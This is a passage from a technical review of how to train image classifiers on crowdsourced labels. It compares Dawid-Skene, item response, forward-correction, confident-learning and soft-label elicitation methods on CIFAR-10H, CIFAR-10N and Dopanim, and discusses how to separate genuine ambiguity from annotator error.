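A full matrix also records the direction of a person's mistakes. If Carl calls half of all deer "horse" but never calls a horse "deer", his "deer" label is strong evidence that the image shows a deer, but his "horse" label is weak evidence that it shows a horse.

How much this helps depends on the annotators. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan et al., 2026) compared both the majority label and the algorithm's answers with the recorded classes, using the F1 score, which is close to accuracy when classes are equally common. On Dopanim, a set of photographs of look-alike animals, the majority label scored 0.812 and the algorithm 0.843. On CIFAR-10H the algorithm had almost nothing to correct, because the majority label differs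 from the recorded class on only about 78 of the 10,000 images. On CIFAR-10N the algorithm scored slightly lower than the majority label, 0.908 compared with 0.912. The amount of data per person probably matters. Dopanim's 20 annotators labeled about 2,600 training images each, while the average annotator in the two CIFAR datasets labeled 200, or about 20 per class, which is little for estimating a ten-by-ten matrix.

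### How ambiguity disappears

Dawid and Skene's model assumes each image has one true class, so it cannot represent an image that could be either of two things. The probability $r_{ik}$ measures uncertainty about which class is the true one, and this uncertainty shrinks as the image receives more votes.

If cats and dogs are equally common and every annotator is right 90% of the time, each vote for "cat" multiplies the odds that the image shows a cat by $0.9/0.1 = 9$, and each vote for "dog" divides them by 9. A vote of 2 to 1 for "cat" gives odds of 9 to 1, or a probability of 0.90. A vote of 30 to 21 gives odds of $9^9$, about 387 million to one, even though a smaller share of annotators said "cat". Only the margin matters, so a vote of 26 to 25 also gives a probability of 0.90.

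Under the model's assumptions, if annotators err 10% of the time, the chance that at least 21 out of 51 err on the same image is about six in a billion. A 30-to-21 vote is therefore strong evidence that the assumptions do not hold for that image. But the algorithm estimates a person's accuracy from all the images that person labeled, and most CIFAR-10H images are easy, so a few contested ones barely lower the estimate. Even if the estimate fell to 60%, the model would still give the majority label a probability of 0.97.

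Other models add a difficulty for each image. Wullschleger and colleagues took theirs from item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyze tests. In its simplest form, annotator $a$ labels image $i$ correctly with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_a - \beta_i)}}$$

where $\theta_a$ is the person's ability and $\beta_i$ the image's difficulty. A contested image can now have a low expected accuracy. Yet even if the difficulty brought that accuracy down to $30/51$, or 59%, the probability of a cat would be 0.96. The model would treat the picture as a cat that people find hard to recognize, when it might be a picture that nobody could identify.

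### Correcting the loss

A network can make use of annotators' error rates without anyone first deciding what each image shows. In forward correction, a method that Giorgio Patrini and colleagues proposed in 2017, the network's output $q$ stands for the true class, and a confusion matrix turns it into a prediction of the labels people will give:

$$o_j = \sum_k q_k T_{kj}$$

The loss for an observed label $j$ is $-\ln o_j$. This is the earlier formula for human votes, with the network's output in place of the careful observer's belief. With many votes, the loss is lowest when $o$ matches the vote shares, if some output $q$ produces that match.

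Suppose annotators call 20% of deer "horse" but never call a horse "deer". If 80% vote "deer" on an image, ordinary training moves the network's probability for "deer" towards 0.8. Corrected training moves it towards 1, because an image that is certainly a deer would get 80% "deer" votes. If 40% vote "deer", corrected training moves the probability towards 0.5, because an image equally likely to show a deer or a horse would get half of 80%. If the matrix of error rates is accurate, the correction removes the annotators' errors and keeps the doubt that the image justifies.

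The table compares this with Dawid and Skene's model for cats and dogs, again assuming that annotators are right 90% of the time.

| Votes for cat and dog | Share for cat | Probability of cat, Dawid and Skene | Output with the lowest corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| 26 to 25 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| 30 to 21 | 0.59 | 0.999999997 | 0.61 |
| 40 to 10 | 0.80 | over 0.999999999 | 0.88 |

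The results differ because Dawid and Skene's model treats all the votes on an image as evidence about a single answer and multiplies their probabilities, while the corrected loss adds one term per vote, as if each annotator had seen a different image of the same kind.

Forward correction needs a matrix that fits the image. If 60% of people mistake deer without antlers for horses, only 40% label them correctly. A network corrected with the 20% average error rate for all deer would learn a 0.5 probability that such an image shows a deer, when the correct probability is 1.

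Developers rarely know the matrix in advance, so later methods learn it together with the classifier. Vikas Raykar and colleagues argued in 2010 for using the items' features to estimate both the classes and the annotators' errors. Filipe Rodrigues and Francisco Pereira applied the idea to deep networks in 2018 with the crowd layer, which places one matrix per annotator on top of the classifier and trains the matrices and classifier with the same gradients. Methods that first combine the votes usually expect more than one label per image, as Herde, Lührs and colleagues (2025) note in *crowd-hpo*, but a joint model can use single labels because it can learn from similar images.

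But joint training can leave it unclear whether votes differ because annotators make mistakes or because the pictures are ambiguous. If 80% of votes on every deer are for "deer", the network can output 0.8 with matrices that treat annotators as perfect, or output 1 with matrices that treat them as wrong a fifth of the time. The loss is the same in both cases because it depends only on the product of output and matrix. In 2019, Ryutaro Tanno and colleagues added a penalty on the trace of each matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries, which are the probabilities of correct labels. The penalty favors the explanation in which annotators make more mistakes. If the pictures really were ambiguous, that explanation would be wrong, and no one could detect the error from the votes.

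### Tests on images

Wullschleger and colleagues trained the same kind of network with several of these methods, using ten random seeds for each. The table gives each method's F1 score against the recorded classes. CoNAL separates the confusions annotators share from their individual ones, and AnnotMix combines annotator matrices with mixup. The item response model is the most detailed of the three versions they tested and was trained jointly with the network. The last row is presumably an upper reference trained on the recorded classes.

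| Training method | CIFAR-10H | CIFAR-10N | Dopanim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.885 | 0.914 | 0.798 |
| Vote shares | 0.909 | 0.921 | 0.790 |
| Dawid and Skene's class probabilities | 0.884 | 0.905 | 0.819 |
| Crowd layer | 0.837 | 0.917 | 0.708 |
| CoNAL | 0.902 | 0.927 | 0.805 |
| AnnotMix | 0.918 | 0.931 | 0.814 |
| Item response model | 0.921 | 0.918 | 0.779 |
| Recorded classes | 0.889 | 0.933 | 0.909 |

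On CIFAR-10H, training on Dawid and Skene's probabilities was no better than training on majority labels. Their Brier scores, measured here against the recorded class, were also similar, at 0.173 and 0.170, while training on vote shares gave 0.136. One would expect the first two methods to perform alike if the algorithm turns nearly every contested vote into near certainty. Training on vote shares even beat training on the recorded classes by two points. The comparison did not include label smoothing, so some of that advantage may come from softer targets alone.

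The order reverses on Dopanim, where Dawid and Skene's probabilities beat vote shares by three points. Its annotators were right only 66% of the time on average, so much of the disagreement is error, and each labeled enough images to reveal a pattern in their mistakes. Results were mixed on CIFAR-10N. Vote shares improved the F1 score but worsened the Brier score from 0.132 to 0.156, presumably because a network trained on three hurried labels per image assigns too little probability to the recorded class.

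AnnotMix beat vote shares on all three datasets, but the comparison did not include a network trained with mixup alone. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, mixup without any votes was more accurate than soft labels, so the annotator matrices may explain only part of AnnotMix's gain. The item response model did best on CIFAR-10H but worse than majority labels on Dopanim. In joint training, it spreads each annotator's errors evenly over the wrong classes, because using the estimated confusions made training unstable. It can therefore represent that people find a deer image hard to label, but not that they tend to call it a horse. The crowd layer had to learn 2,571 matrices for CIFAR-10H, and its results varied widely between seeds.

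Wullschleger and colleagues did not tune the settings of any method, and tuning can change the ranking. Herde and colleagues tested 13 methods on 35 versions of five datasets, two of them image datasets. On one dataset of news articles, tuning moved the crowd layer from first place to fifth and another method from ninth to first. Training on majority labels ranked last overall however they chose the settings. They did not test training on vote shares (soft labels), so their benchmark supports modeling annotators over majority voting but does not show whether modeling annotators is better than training on vote shares.

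Some tests on CIFAR-10H remove most of its ordinary disagreement. *Meta-learning Representations for Learning from Multiple Annotators* (2025) followed earlier work in keeping only the 25 least accurate annotators, because large numbers of annotators are expensive and rare in practice. These 25 made at most 5,000 of the 511,400 judgments. A method that does well on this subset can cope with poor annotators but may still handle careful annotators' uncertainty badly.

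All of these scores measure how well a network recovers the recorded class, so a method could rank first even if its network makes fully confident predictions on images that nobody can identify.

### Mistakes that most annotators share

Errors are easier to correct for when annotators make them independently. When Wullschleger and colleagues replaced the labels of up to half of Dopanim's annotators with random ones, their models' advantage over majority voting grew. Random labels match other labels only by chance, so the models can identify the annotators who gave them and discount their labels.

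When many annotators make the same mistake, Dawid and Skene's algorithm can infer the wrong label and penalize the annotators who were right. Suppose one deer in ten has no antlers and 60% of people call such a deer a horse. With 51 votes, a typical result is 31 to 20 for "horse", and the algorithm gives that label a probability close to 1. Someone who labels 20 horses and 20 deer correctly will have seen about two of these deer. The algorithm counts both as horses that she mistook for deer, which gives her an error rate of 2 in 22, or 9%, on horses. A colleague who calls both of them horses but otherwise labels the same images correctly appears to have made no mistakes. Wullschleger and colleagues warn of the same effect on people who hold valid minority views.

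They also describe an exact form of the problem for two classes. Reversing every true label, along with the sign of every ability and difficulty, leaves the probability of all the votes unchanged. It is therefore impossible to tell from the votes alone whether the annotators are mostly competent or mostly wrong. The researchers start from the majority labels to steer the algorithm towards the solution in which annotators are mostly competent. This is reasonable when most labels are right, but for deer without antlers most are wrong.

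More votes from the same kind of people will not solve this, but trusted labels can. *Data Annotation as Measurement* describes the common practice of having experts label a subset of the data and treating their answers as the truth. If experts confirm that certain images show deer, the share of annotators who called them horses is a direct estimate of the confusion rate. But the sample has to include enough of the images that annotators confuse. A random sample of 100 deer images would include only about ten without antlers. With one vote on each of those, the estimate of the 60% confusion rate would have a standard error of 15 percentage points. To look for antlerless deer separately, the experts would have to know in advance that antlers matter.

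Annotators who differ from one another can also help. Suppose three people with an accuracy of 95% on other images say "deer", while four with an accuracy of 65% say "horse". If errors are independent and the two classes are equally common, the odds of a deer are

$$\frac{(0.95/0.05)^3}{(0.65/0.35)^4} \approx 577$$

and the minority wins easily. For this to work, people who do better elsewhere must also do better on these deer, and the seven must not have copied or learned the mistake from a common source. CIFAR-10H offers little scope for such comparisons, since any two of its annotators have only about four images in common on average. The algorithm has to compare each of them mainly with the crowd's consensus, which contains the shared mistake.

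### Confident learning

Most datasets have one label per image, so researchers cannot compare annotators. Confident learning instead compares the labels with a network's predictions. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied it to search for label errors in the test sets of ten widely used image, text and audio datasets.

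The method first needs predictions for each image from a network that has not trained on it, for example through cross-validation. It then estimates a table with the labeled class in the rows and the true class in the columns. An image labeled "cat" counts as a dog if the network's probability for "dog" is at least as high as its average on images labeled "dog". The entries off the diagonal add up to the estimated share of wrong labels, say 3%. The method then ranks all images by the network's probability for the labeled class minus its highest probability for any other class, and flags the lowest 3%.

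Northcutt and colleagues had crowd workers check the flagged items, or a random sample where there were too many. Five workers compared each item with clear examples of the recorded and predicted classes, and chose one class, both or neither. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five chose the recorded class alone. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flagged labels as errors, which implies that at least 3.3% of the test labels in the ten datasets are wrong. The 3.3% is a minimum because nobody checked the unflagged items.

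In CIFAR-10, the method flagged 275 of the 10,000 test images, and the workers confirmed 54 as errors. They agreed on a replacement label for only 18 of these. On four others, most workers rejected both classes, and on the remaining 32, no answer had a majority. Most of the "errors" are therefore images that divided the workers, and many of them may be ambiguous.

Two steps in the procedure produce this result. The table assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, so a blurred cat gets the same chance as a sharp one. In the ranking, if the network gives a blurred cat 0.4 for "cat" and 0.6 for "dog", the difference is −0.2, and the method may flag the image even though 0.4 is a fair estimate and the label is right. Northcutt and colleagues show several false alarms of this kind, including a shape that might be a potato. The check by five workers does not remove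 all of them. If 60% of people would choose the recorded class, fewer than three of the five workers will choose it 32% of the time, and the image then counts as an error although its label is the most popular answer.

The estimated error rate for ImageNet depends heavily on what counts as an error. Experts found problems with 16% of the images that the method had not flagged, so Northcutt and colleagues estimate that closer to 20% of all labels are wrong, instead of 6%. But only a fifth of the problems in unflagged images were wrong labels with a clear replacement. In more than half, the image fit both classes.

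Confident learning can also miss shared mistakes, because a network that has learned them from the labels predicts the same wrong classes. Northcutt and colleagues found signs that larger networks learn such errors more readily. On the ImageNet images with corrected labels, the large network NASNet ranked first of 34 against the original labels and 29th against the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 went from last to first. Part of the reversal follows from the design, since no prediction can match both labels. Taking the corrected labels from a ResNet-50's predictions also favors similar networks, and ResNet-50 itself rose to second place. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-10, but that comparison used only 18 images.

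### Splitting disagreement into components

Chew and colleagues use a mixed-effects model to estimate the three parts of their error formula (item difficulty, annotator tendencies and momentary lapses). This is a regression in which each item, annotator and labeling session can raise or lower the odds of an error. They also allow for a fourth component, $\delta_{ij}$, a stable difference in how annotator $i$ understands item $j$, so two people can give different labels without either making a mistake.

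They tested the framework on text, using 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had decided whether the second sentence in each pair follows from the first, and had explained each answer in writing. Two months later, the same four judged all the labels and explanations without knowing who had written them.

Chew and colleagues first counted every departure from the consensus label as an error. Under this definition, error rates varied more between items than between annotators or sessions. The standard deviation in the log-odds of an error was 0.74 for items, 0.30 for annotators and 0.22 for sessions. A typical error rate of 18% therefore rises to 32% on an item one standard deviation harder than average, but only to 23% for an annotator one standard deviation more error-prone than average.

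When Chew and colleagues counted a label as an error only if the person who gave it later rejected it, the standard deviation changed to 1.19 for annotators and 0.05 for items. Items they classed as ambiguous had nine times the odds of an error by the consensus standard, but about a third lower odds by the annotators' own standard. People stood by their answers to ambiguous items even when others disagreed. The ninefold figure is partly circular, because the researchers used the annotations to identify ambiguous items. Some pairs of annotators also accepted each other's answers more often than their general strictness would predict. The researchers conclude that much of the disagreement reflects stable differences in interpretation, although they acknowledge that a shared shortcut or shared training could produce the same pattern.

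With only four annotators, the estimates of how much people differ are rough, and Chew and colleagues caution that the model's components can be hard to separate when data are sparse. The consensus standard also treats a mistake as correct if most annotators share it, as Dawid and Skene's algorithm does. A simpler version of the model, applied to CIFAR-10H, could separate differences between images from differences between annotators, but not ambiguity from systematic confusion. The sentence data are more informative because the annotators reviewed their own answers, and a label that an annotator later rejects is much more likely to be a mistake than one the annotator defends.

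## Collecting judgments that distinguish ambiguity from error

Statistical models can detect careless annotators from existing labels, but they can't distinguish a picture that nobody could identify from one that most people misread. To do that, researchers need more information from the annotators. They can ask people how sure they are and why they chose a label, show them the same picture twice, or show them a better picture of the same object.

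### Asking for probabilities

A vote doesn't record how sure the annotator was, so votes can be unanimous even when every annotator was in doubt. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, by Katherine Collins, Umang Bhatt and Adrian Weller, therefore argues for asking each annotator for probabilities.

The researchers recruited 248 people in the United States to judge 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The CIFAR-10H votes were especially divided on 886 of these images and nearly unanimous on the rest. Each person judged 25 images and saw two of them again. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10S, has 6,200 soft labels, or about six per image.

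For each image, annotators named the most likely class and gave it a probability from 0 to 100. They could add a second class with its own probability, and they ticked every class the image definitely did not show. Two classes seemed enough because about 77% of CIFAR-10H images have votes for at most two classes.

If an annotator gives "truck" 70% and "automobile" 20% and rules out all six animals, the remaining 10% is split equally between the two classes left, airplane and ship. The soft label is then 0.70 truck, 0.20 automobile, 0.05 airplane and 0.05 ship. When annotators put the full 100% on their top one or two classes without ruling out all the others, the researchers reserve a small share for the classes still possible. The image's final label is the average of its annotators' soft labels.

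Averaging annotators' probability estimates discards information that helps distinguish ambiguity from error. If three annotators are certain of "cat" and two are certain of "dog", the average is 0.6 to 0.4, the same as if all five had individually answered 0.6 to 0.4. In the first case, some annotators have probably misread the picture or define the classes differently, whereas in the second the picture is probably unclear.

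Collins and colleagues also asked annotators to consider how 100 crowd workers might respond, because taking other people's perspective can make answers more representative. But this instruction can lead annotators to forecast other people's mistakes. Someone who recognizes a deer but expects 30 of the workers to call it a horse might give "deer" only 70%. Asking separately about the annotator's own belief and about other people's answers would avoid this problem.

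### Six annotators compared with 51

To test the labels, Collins and colleagues trained three network designs from scratch on 7,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They varied the labels of only 900 images and used the recorded class for the other 6,100. The table shows the results on 3,000 held-out images, scored against CIFAR-10H votes. The uniform label presumably gives every class probability 0.1.

| Labels for the 900 images | Cross-entropy to votes | Calibration error | Loss after FGSM attack |
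|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded class | 2.026 | 0.277 | 15.5 |
| Uniform label | 1.599 | 0.203 | 10.2 |
| CIFAR-10H, about 51 annotators | 1.325 | 0.201 | 8.8 |
| CIFAR-10S, about 6 annotators | 1.369 | 0.203 | 8.9 |

The six annotators' labels did about as well as the votes of 51. The paper reports that they matched in accuracy, calibration and robustness, but its tables contain no accuracy figures, and the loss after an FGSM attack is weak evidence of robustness. The match in calibration also means little, because the uniform labels did equally well without any annotators. Only the cross-entropy shows a clear benefit from human information. When the researchers drew one annotator's label for each training step instead of averaging, CIFAR-10S did slightly better (1.281 compared with 1.293), but the difference is well within the margin of error.

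Using fewer annotators did not reduce the total work. Answering all the questions about an image took a median of 32 seconds, while a CIFAR-10H vote on the same images took about 1.8. Six full sets of answers therefore take 192 seconds per image, and 51 votes take about 92. The CIFAR-10H total excludes practice and attention checks, and counting whole sessions, at up to 4.5 seconds per image, raises it to as much as 230 seconds. Wages were also similar. Six sets of answers at the base rate of $8 an hour cost about 43 cents per image, and 51 CIFAR-10H votes cost about 38 cents. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no clear advantage when annotation time is considered. It makes most sense where annotators are scarce, as in medicine.

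### Whether people can state probabilities

Psychologists have documented many biases in how people judge probabilities. An annotator who reports 90% confidence may be right much less often than that, and two people may mean different things by "50%". Collins and colleagues reply that careful questioning can produce reliable answers, and that forcing an unsure person to pick one class loses even more information. This is a good argument against relying on a single vote, but a weaker one against 50 votes, because the split among them already reflects some of the doubt.

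The exact probabilities that annotators state may not matter much for training. The researchers built a simpler label that ignored the stated probabilities and gave equal weight to an annotator's two most likely classes. Its cross-entropy to the CIFAR-10H votes was 1.300. Using the stated probabilities lowered this to 1.287, and using the ruled-out classes as well lowered it to 1.281. The paper concludes that probabilities help, but these differences are smaller than the margins of error, which are 0.06 or more. The paper estimates that naming two classes would take about 13 seconds instead of 32.

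Confident mistakes are a more serious problem. Someone who is convinced that a deer is a horse will give "horse" a high probability, and the answer will look reliable. In CIFAR-10S, the annotator's first choice matched the recorded class about 84% of the time, and one of the top two choices matched it 92% of the time. So in about half of the mismatches, the annotator had considered the recorded class and ranked it second. The other half are more likely to be errors, although some of those pictures may be unrecognizable or have the wrong recorded class.

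### How many annotators are enough

The number of ordinary votes an image needs depends on what the developer wants to learn from them. In the 2026 study of sentence pairs, Kohli drew between 3 and 100 votes per item, trained a language model on each sample, and calculated how much of the full distribution's improvement over majority labels each model achieved. A smaller experiment used chatbot conversations that people had rated as safe or unsafe.

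| Votes per item | KL divergence, sentences | Entropy correlation, sentences | KL divergence, safety | Entropy correlation, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% | 90% | 62% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% | 93% | 69% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% | 96% | 83% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% | 97% | 90% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 93% |

Three votes per item are nearly enough to match people's probabilities on average, but not to learn which items divide them. An item with an 80-to-20 split has an entropy of 0.50. Three votes on it are unanimous 52% of the time, which gives an entropy of 0, and otherwise split two to one, which gives 0.64. Kohli found that entropies computed from three votes correlated at only 0.44 with those from all 100, compared with 0.74 for ten votes and 0.85 for twenty.

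Adding a third of a vote to each of the three classes before calculating the shares can partly make up for having few votes. With this adjustment, ten annotators did almost as well as 100 on KL divergence, but the entropy correlation did not improve significantly. Kohli kept the number of items fixed, so the experiment does not show whether a developer with a limited budget should buy more votes per image or label more images.

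The entropy correlation is the more relevant measure for finding ambiguous images, and it supports collecting at least 20 votes, although the number may differ for photographs with ten classes.

### Separating ambiguity from sampling error

With few votes, it is also hard to tell whether one image really divides people more than another. Klugmann and Kondermann (2025), in *Quantifying Ambiguity in Categorical Annotations*, propose a measure of ambiguity that comes with an estimate of its own uncertainty. Annotators can choose a class or answer "can't solve". Ambiguity is the probability that an annotator answers "can't solve", or else picks a different class from a second annotator who does choose one:

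$$\text{amb}(q) = 1 - \frac{1}{1 - q_{\text{cs}}} \sum_k q_k^2$$

Here $q_k$ is the share of people who choose class $k$, and $q_{\text{cs}}$ is the share who answer "can't solve". If everyone answers "can't solve", the ambiguity is 1. For a split of 0.8 cat and 0.2 dog, the ambiguity is $1 - 0.64 - 0.04 = 0.32$. If a quarter of those who said "cat" had answered "can't solve" instead, it would be $1 - (0.36 + 0.04)/0.8 = 0.50$.

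The formula requires the shares in the whole population of annotators. Shares from a small sample give too low a value on average, because a few people often agree by chance. If nobody answers "can't solve", the estimate of ambiguity is on average a fifth too low with five votes and a fiftieth too low with fifty.

Klugmann and Kondermann therefore calculate how plausible each possible set of population shares is, given the votes. They start by treating all sets as equally likely, using a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over sets of shares. In effect, this adds one imaginary vote to each answer. For a task with the answers "cat", "dog" and "can't solve", four votes for "cat" and one for "dog" give an average ambiguity of 0.44 with a standard deviation of 0.13. With 40 votes to 10, the average is 0.34 and the standard deviation 0.06. More votes would reduce the standard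 deviation further, but the ambiguity would remain.

The imaginary votes matter more when there are many classes. CIFAR-10's ten classes plus "can't solve" would add eleven imaginary votes, raising the average ambiguity for the 40-to-10 vote from 0.34 to 0.50. The researchers acknowledge that no starting assumption is best for every task. For ten classes, adding a fraction of a vote per answer would distort the result less.

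The method treats all annotators as interchangeable, so it counts any lasting disagreement as ambiguity. If 30% of people mistake a deer for a horse, the measure approaches 0.42 as votes accumulate, even if a careful observer would have no doubt that it's a deer. The "can't solve" option gives better evidence. If many people choose it, the picture probably lacks information. If opinion is split and nobody chooses it, it's more likely that people are systematically confusing the classes or defining them differently.

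### Response times and repeated judgments

The response times stored in CIFAR-10H can help find votes made too quickly, but slow votes are harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues found that people did worse on images that took them longer to label, so a slow answer probably indicates a difficult image more than a careful annotator. Response times may not reveal systematic confusion at all, because someone convinced that a deer is a horse has no reason to hesitate.

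Asking people to judge the same image twice measures slips more directly. A person is unlikely to misclick twice on the same image, but a misconception should produce the same wrong answer both times. When Collins and colleagues showed people two images a second time, about 7% changed which class they rated most likely. The rest changed the probability they gave that class by 6% on average.

These figures put an upper limit on the slip rate. If annotators slip independently at a rate of $\epsilon$ per judgment, their two answers differ about $2\epsilon$ of the time. Even if slips caused all of the 7% of changes, $\epsilon$ would be about 3.5%. Since 16% of first choices did not match the recorded class, slips can explain at most about a quarter of the mismatches. The limit is approximate because the 7% is only about 17 people.

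Asking the same person to label an image twice is less useful for separating ambiguity from systematic confusion, because an unsure person may remember the first answer and repeat it, or may choose the class that seems slightly more likely both times. A longer gap between the two judgments would reduce the effect of memory.

### A second look with reasons

People recognize some of their own mistakes when they see their answers again alongside other people's reasoning. In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) used this to separate errors from legitimate differences of judgment about 500 pairs of sentences, apparently the same ones that Chew and colleagues later analyzed. Annotators had to decide whether the first sentence makes the second true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral).

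In the first round, four annotators could choose several labels for each pair and had to explain each label they chose. In the second, they judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations, including their own, made sense for its label. A label counts as an error if none of the annotators who chose it approved their own explanation.

In one pair, the first sentence states that newspaper preprints might cost "as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the second that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose "neutral" because the first sentence gives no maximum price, and they stood by it. One chose "entailment" and another "contradiction", but both later rejected their own explanations, so those two labels are errors. Two of the other annotators had accepted the explanation for "contradiction", so a rule based on other people's approval would have kept that label.

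Annotators approved 89% of their own explanations. Removing the errors lowered the average number of different labels per pair from 1.76 to 1.50, so about two thirds of the variation beyond one label per pair remained. Weber-Genzel and colleagues chose pairs that earlier annotators had disagreed about, so a random sample would probably contain less legitimate variation.

The researchers then tested whether automatic methods could find the 129 errors among the 878 different labels. Each method ranked the labels from most to least suspicious. Average precision summarizes how close the errors are to the top of the ranking.

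| Ranking method | Average precision | Errors in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7% | 15 |
| Network's confidence during training | 22.8% | 24 |
| GPT-4's rating of the explanations | 31.3% | 46 |
| Votes of 100 crowd workers | 32.5% | 35 |
| Votes of the four annotators | 40.8% | 42 |
| Approval by the other annotators | 46.5% | 47 |
| Votes of the four annotators, with ties broken by the network | 50.4% | not given |

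The network's confidence during training, which resembles the signal used in confident learning, was only slightly better than chance on its own. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, found almost as many errors in its top 100 as the other annotators did, but unlike the network, it was given the explanations. Newer language models might do better. The definition of an error also favors methods that count the four annotators' votes, because a label chosen by all four is an error only if all four reject their own explanations, which will rarely happen.

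Weber-Genzel and colleagues expect the procedure to work for other tasks but tested it only on English sentences. Annotators of photographs could point to the features behind their choice. Someone who called a deer a horse might withdraw the label after reading that the animal's neck is too thin and its tail too short. But many people can't explain how they recognize an animal, and "it looks like a horse" would not help anyone reconsider. A persuasive explanation could also talk someone out of a correct answer. If all the annotators share a misconception, nobody will write the explanation that corrects it.

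### Comparing small and full-size pictures

Researchers could also show some people the 32-by-32-pixel version of a photograph and others the full-size original, then compare their answers. CIFAR-10's originals may be hard to find, but the shrunken ImageNet photographs that Peterson and colleagues used as test images also exist at full size.

If people disagree about the label for a small image but agree when they see it at full size, the object has a clear class and the loss of detail caused the disagreement. This does not prove that the small image was ambiguous, because it may still have contained enough detail to identify the object.

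The full-size originals can serve as an answer key to help determine whether viewers' doubt about small pictures was justified. Suppose careful viewers examine many small pictures and give a hundred of them a 60% probability of showing a cat and a 40% probability of showing a dog. If about 60 of the originals show cats, the doubt was justified. If 95 do, the small pictures probably contained evidence that the viewers missed or gave too little weight. This test measures people's calibration against the true class, so it works only for groups of images.

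Disagreement that persists at full size must have another cause, such as unclear instructions, a picture that shows objects from two classes, or annotators who lack the necessary knowledge. Someone who doesn't know that many deer have no antlers can mistake an antlerless deer for a horse at any resolution.

### Discounting doubtful votes

Once researchers have collected confidence ratings or second judgments, they need a rule for turning them into a target. Vasilakes, Zerva and Ananiadou (2025), in *Subjective Logic Encodings*, treat each label as an opinion made up of belief in the classes and uncertainty, which together add up to 1. If annotator $m$ votes for one class with uncertainty $u_m$ and has a reliability of $r_m$ between 0 and 1, the belief in that class is

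$$b_m = r_m (1 - u_m)$$

and the rest, $1 - b_m$, is uncertainty. Combining opinions amounts to adding up $b_m / (1 - b_m)$ for each class. A vote with a belief of 0.9 therefore counts as 9, while a vote with a belief of 0.5 counts as 1. As votes accumulate, the overall uncertainty shrinks, and whatever is left goes to all classes equally.

In simulations with ten annotators per item, this method recovered the original labels much better than vote shares did, with an F1 score of 0.80 compared with 0.60, averaged over a range of annotator reliabilities. But the simulations included reliability information that real datasets rarely have. On CIFAR-10S, which includes confidence but no reliability scores, a network trained on ordinary soft labels had a slightly better F1 score (0.661) than one trained on these combined opinions (0.649). Vasilakes and colleagues call their results on real data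 mixed and note that none of the datasets contained every kind of uncertainty the method can use.

### Three targets for one image

Suppose ten people label a small photograph of an animal, state their confidence, and later review their answers alongside other people's reasons.

| Annotators | First answer | Stated confidence | Second look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Deer | 90% | Keep the label |
| 3 | Horse | 60% | Keep the label |
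| 2 | Horse | 60% | Withdraw it after reading about the animal's neck |
| 1 | Frog | 90% | Withdraws it at once as a misplaced click |

A developer could keep all the votes as they are, or drop the withdrawn votes and weight the others by confidence. Weighting gives "deer" $4 \times 0.9 = 3.6$ and "horse" $3 \times 0.6 = 1.8$. The developer could also ask an expert which labels are wrong and replace those labels. If the expert says the animal is a deer, all ten labels become "deer".

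The next table shows the resulting targets and the expected cross-entropy of a network that reproduces them. It covers two cases, one where the picture clearly shows a deer and one where a deer and a horse are equally likely. For the expert's label, the network assigns 0.99 to "deer" and 0.01 to "horse", because a softmax cannot reach exactly 1.

| Rule | Target | Loss if clearly a deer | Loss if even odds |
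|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the votes | 0.5 horse, 0.4 deer, 0.1 frog | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Discount doubtful votes | 0.67 deer, 0.33 horse | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Replace labels judged wrong | 1.0 deer | 0.01 | 2.31 |

Anyone who keeps the votes assumes either that people's disagreement reflects ambiguity in the picture or that the network is meant to predict what people will say. In this example, keeping them means counting an obvious misclick and making "horse" the main label.

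Discounting assumes that confident people are right more often and that people withdraw their labels for good reasons. But on ambiguous pictures, the people who admit to being unsure can be the ones who judged best, and discounting their votes then gives more influence to the overconfident. The result also depends on the formula. If the stated confidence is used as the belief, the method of Vasilakes and colleagues would turn the same seven remaining votes into about 0.87 deer and 0.11 horse.

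Replacing labels assumes that the expert is right and that the picture justifies certainty. On images like this one, it beats discounting only if the animal is a deer at least 90% of the time. Replacing them is safer when the expert works from full-size originals. If half of the animals that look like this are horses, the expert will label half of the pictures "horse", and a network that does not memorize individual images can learn the 50% odds from one-hot labels.
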